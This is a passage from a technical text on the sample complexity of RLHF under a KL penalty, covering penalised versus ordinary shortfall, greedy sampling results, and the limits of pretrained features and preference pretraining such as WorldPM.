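The usual KL penalty for moving away from the base model can reduce the number of comparisons needed from the order of 1/ε² to 1/ε, if ε is the permitted error in the *penalised* reward, which is the reward minus β times the KL divergence. For a reward r, the best penalised policy is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This formula makes small errors in the reward less harmful. Without a penalty, the best policy always picks the response with the highest estimated reward, so a tiny error can switch it entirely from one response to another. The penalty reduces this to a slight change in the probability of each response. In the table, the base model gives responses A and B equally often, β is 1, and the learner wrongly believes that B is better.

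| True advantage of A | Estimated advantage of A | Shortfall without a penalty | Penalised shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0050 |
| 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00125 |

Halving the error halves the shortfall without a penalty but divides the penalised shortfall by four. The penalised reward is like a smooth hill with the best policy at the top, where a small step sideways loses hardly any height. The penalised shortfall is therefore roughly the squared error in the reward divided by β. For a reward with d weights, the squared error shrinks as d/n after n comparisons, so the learner needs

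$$n\;\propto\;\frac{d}{\beta\,\varepsilon}$$

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) proves a bound of this kind for comparisons. Apart from the logarithm of the size of the reward class, the number grows as

$$\max\left\{\frac{D^2}{\beta^2},\;\frac{1}{\beta\,\varepsilon}\right\}$$

where D is a coverage coefficient for the base model. The same paper proves a matching lower bound of 1/(βε) for numerical rewards when ε is small enough. But the 1/ε term is the larger one only if ε is below β/D². With β = 0.1 and D = 10, that means an error of less than 0.001. At lower accuracies, coverage determines the bound. SpannerSampling also achieves the 1/(βε) rate when ε is at most β, and its number of reward queries doesn't depend on coverage.

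The anchor can also make deliberate exploration unnecessary in theory. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies an algorithm that compares responses from the current policy with responses from the base model. It fits the preferences by maximum likelihood and switches to the best penalised policy for that fit, without an exploration bonus or a pessimistic correction. Wu, Yang and colleagues prove that its total penalised regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, both for the Bradley–Terry model and for preferences that may form cycles. With fixed data that cover the best policy, the number of comparisons needed grows as 1/ε.

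Greedy policies fail in the examples of Zhu and colleagues, which have no penalty for departing from the base model. With the penalty and rewards between 0 and 1, every candidate policy keeps the probability of each response within a factor of e^(1/β) of its probability under the base model. Any response that the base model can give therefore remains possible. However, the regret bound for online learning that allows cyclic preferences includes e^(1/β) as a factor. This is about 22,000 for β = 0.1 and about 5 × 10²¹ for β = 0.02, the value that Li and Yan report for InstructGPT. With factors this large, the logarithmic growth does not guarantee that a small number of comparisons will be enough.

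### What a small penalised error means

A policy can be nearly optimal for the penalised objective and still be poor. Suppose the good response has reward 1, all others have reward 0, and the base model gives the good response once in a million tries. With β = 0.1, the best penalised policy gives it only about 2% of the time, because giving it more often would increase the KL penalty by more than the reward. The highest possible penalised reward is about 0.002, so the base model is already 0.01-optimal without any human feedback, although it almost never gives the good response.

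To find a policy with a high ordinary reward, the developer has to choose a smaller β. If the best policy has a KL divergence of K from the base model, a policy with a penalised shortfall of ε has an ordinary shortfall of at most

$$\varepsilon+\beta K$$

To keep the second term near ε, β must be about ε/K. Substituting this into 1/(βε) gives K/ε², which is the usual 1/ε² rate multiplied by K, the distance between the base model and the best policy. In the example, K is about 13.8, so for ε = 0.1 the developer would need a β of about 0.007.

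The fast rate therefore saves feedback only if the penalty is part of the goal, for example because the developer wants to stay close to the base model's fluent responses and familiar behaviour. If the penalty is only a safeguard against errors in the reward model, the penalised shortfall doesn't measure what the developer cares about.

### When the pretrained model has the wrong preferences

Relying on pretraining is risky because the model may not suit the people whose preferences matter. Its features may leave out something they care about, it may rarely produce what they want, or the penalty may keep the policy close to behaviour they dislike. More feedback doesn't solve the last problem if the penalty is fixed. In the example with β = 0.1, the policy would give the good response only 2% of the time even if the learner knew every reward exactly.

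Pretrained features can help when comparisons are scarce, even if they cannot represent the owner's reward exactly. Suppose ten such features leave an error of 0.1, while a table with 400 entries could represent the reward exactly. With the constants set to one, the error after n comparisons is √(10/n) + 0.1 with the features and √(400/n) with the table.

| Comparisons | Error with ten features | Error with the table |
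|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 28,000 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The pretrained features help the learner up to about 28,000 comparisons and limit it after that. Developers can avoid this limit by continuing to train the features, but the learner then needs enough new feedback to correct them.

The results for WorldPM only partly fit this pattern. With the 72-billion-parameter model, the forum stage lowered the score on 1 of 22 measures after fine-tuning on 7,000 comparisons, on 5 after 100,000 and on 8 after 800,000. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it lowered the score on 3, 4 and 2 measures, respectively. Many of these drops were smaller than one percentage point and may be noise.

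The tests of taste give clearer evidence of a mismatch. Early in the forum stage, the reward model picked the preferred answer 82% of the time when that answer was the longer one, but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter one. With more training, the model relied less on length and became more accurate when the preferred answer was shorter. Chatbot Arena visitors and GPT-4 often favour longer or more heavily formatted answers, and this counted against the improved model.

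Wang, Lin and colleagues also used the forum-trained models to choose the best of 256 responses. On an automatic test that tends to reward length, the largest model did best after 600,000 forum pairs. On another test, whose judge was instructed to value concise answers, it kept improving until about 10 million pairs. So the best amount of preference pretraining depended on whose preferences the test measured.

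Differences in style explain only part of the mismatch. After a statistical correction for length and formatting, the largest model did better than the middle-sized one on most of the tests of taste, but more forum data still didn't improve the results. Wang, Lin and colleagues suspect that the forum's preferences conflict with the test labels in other ways they haven't identified.
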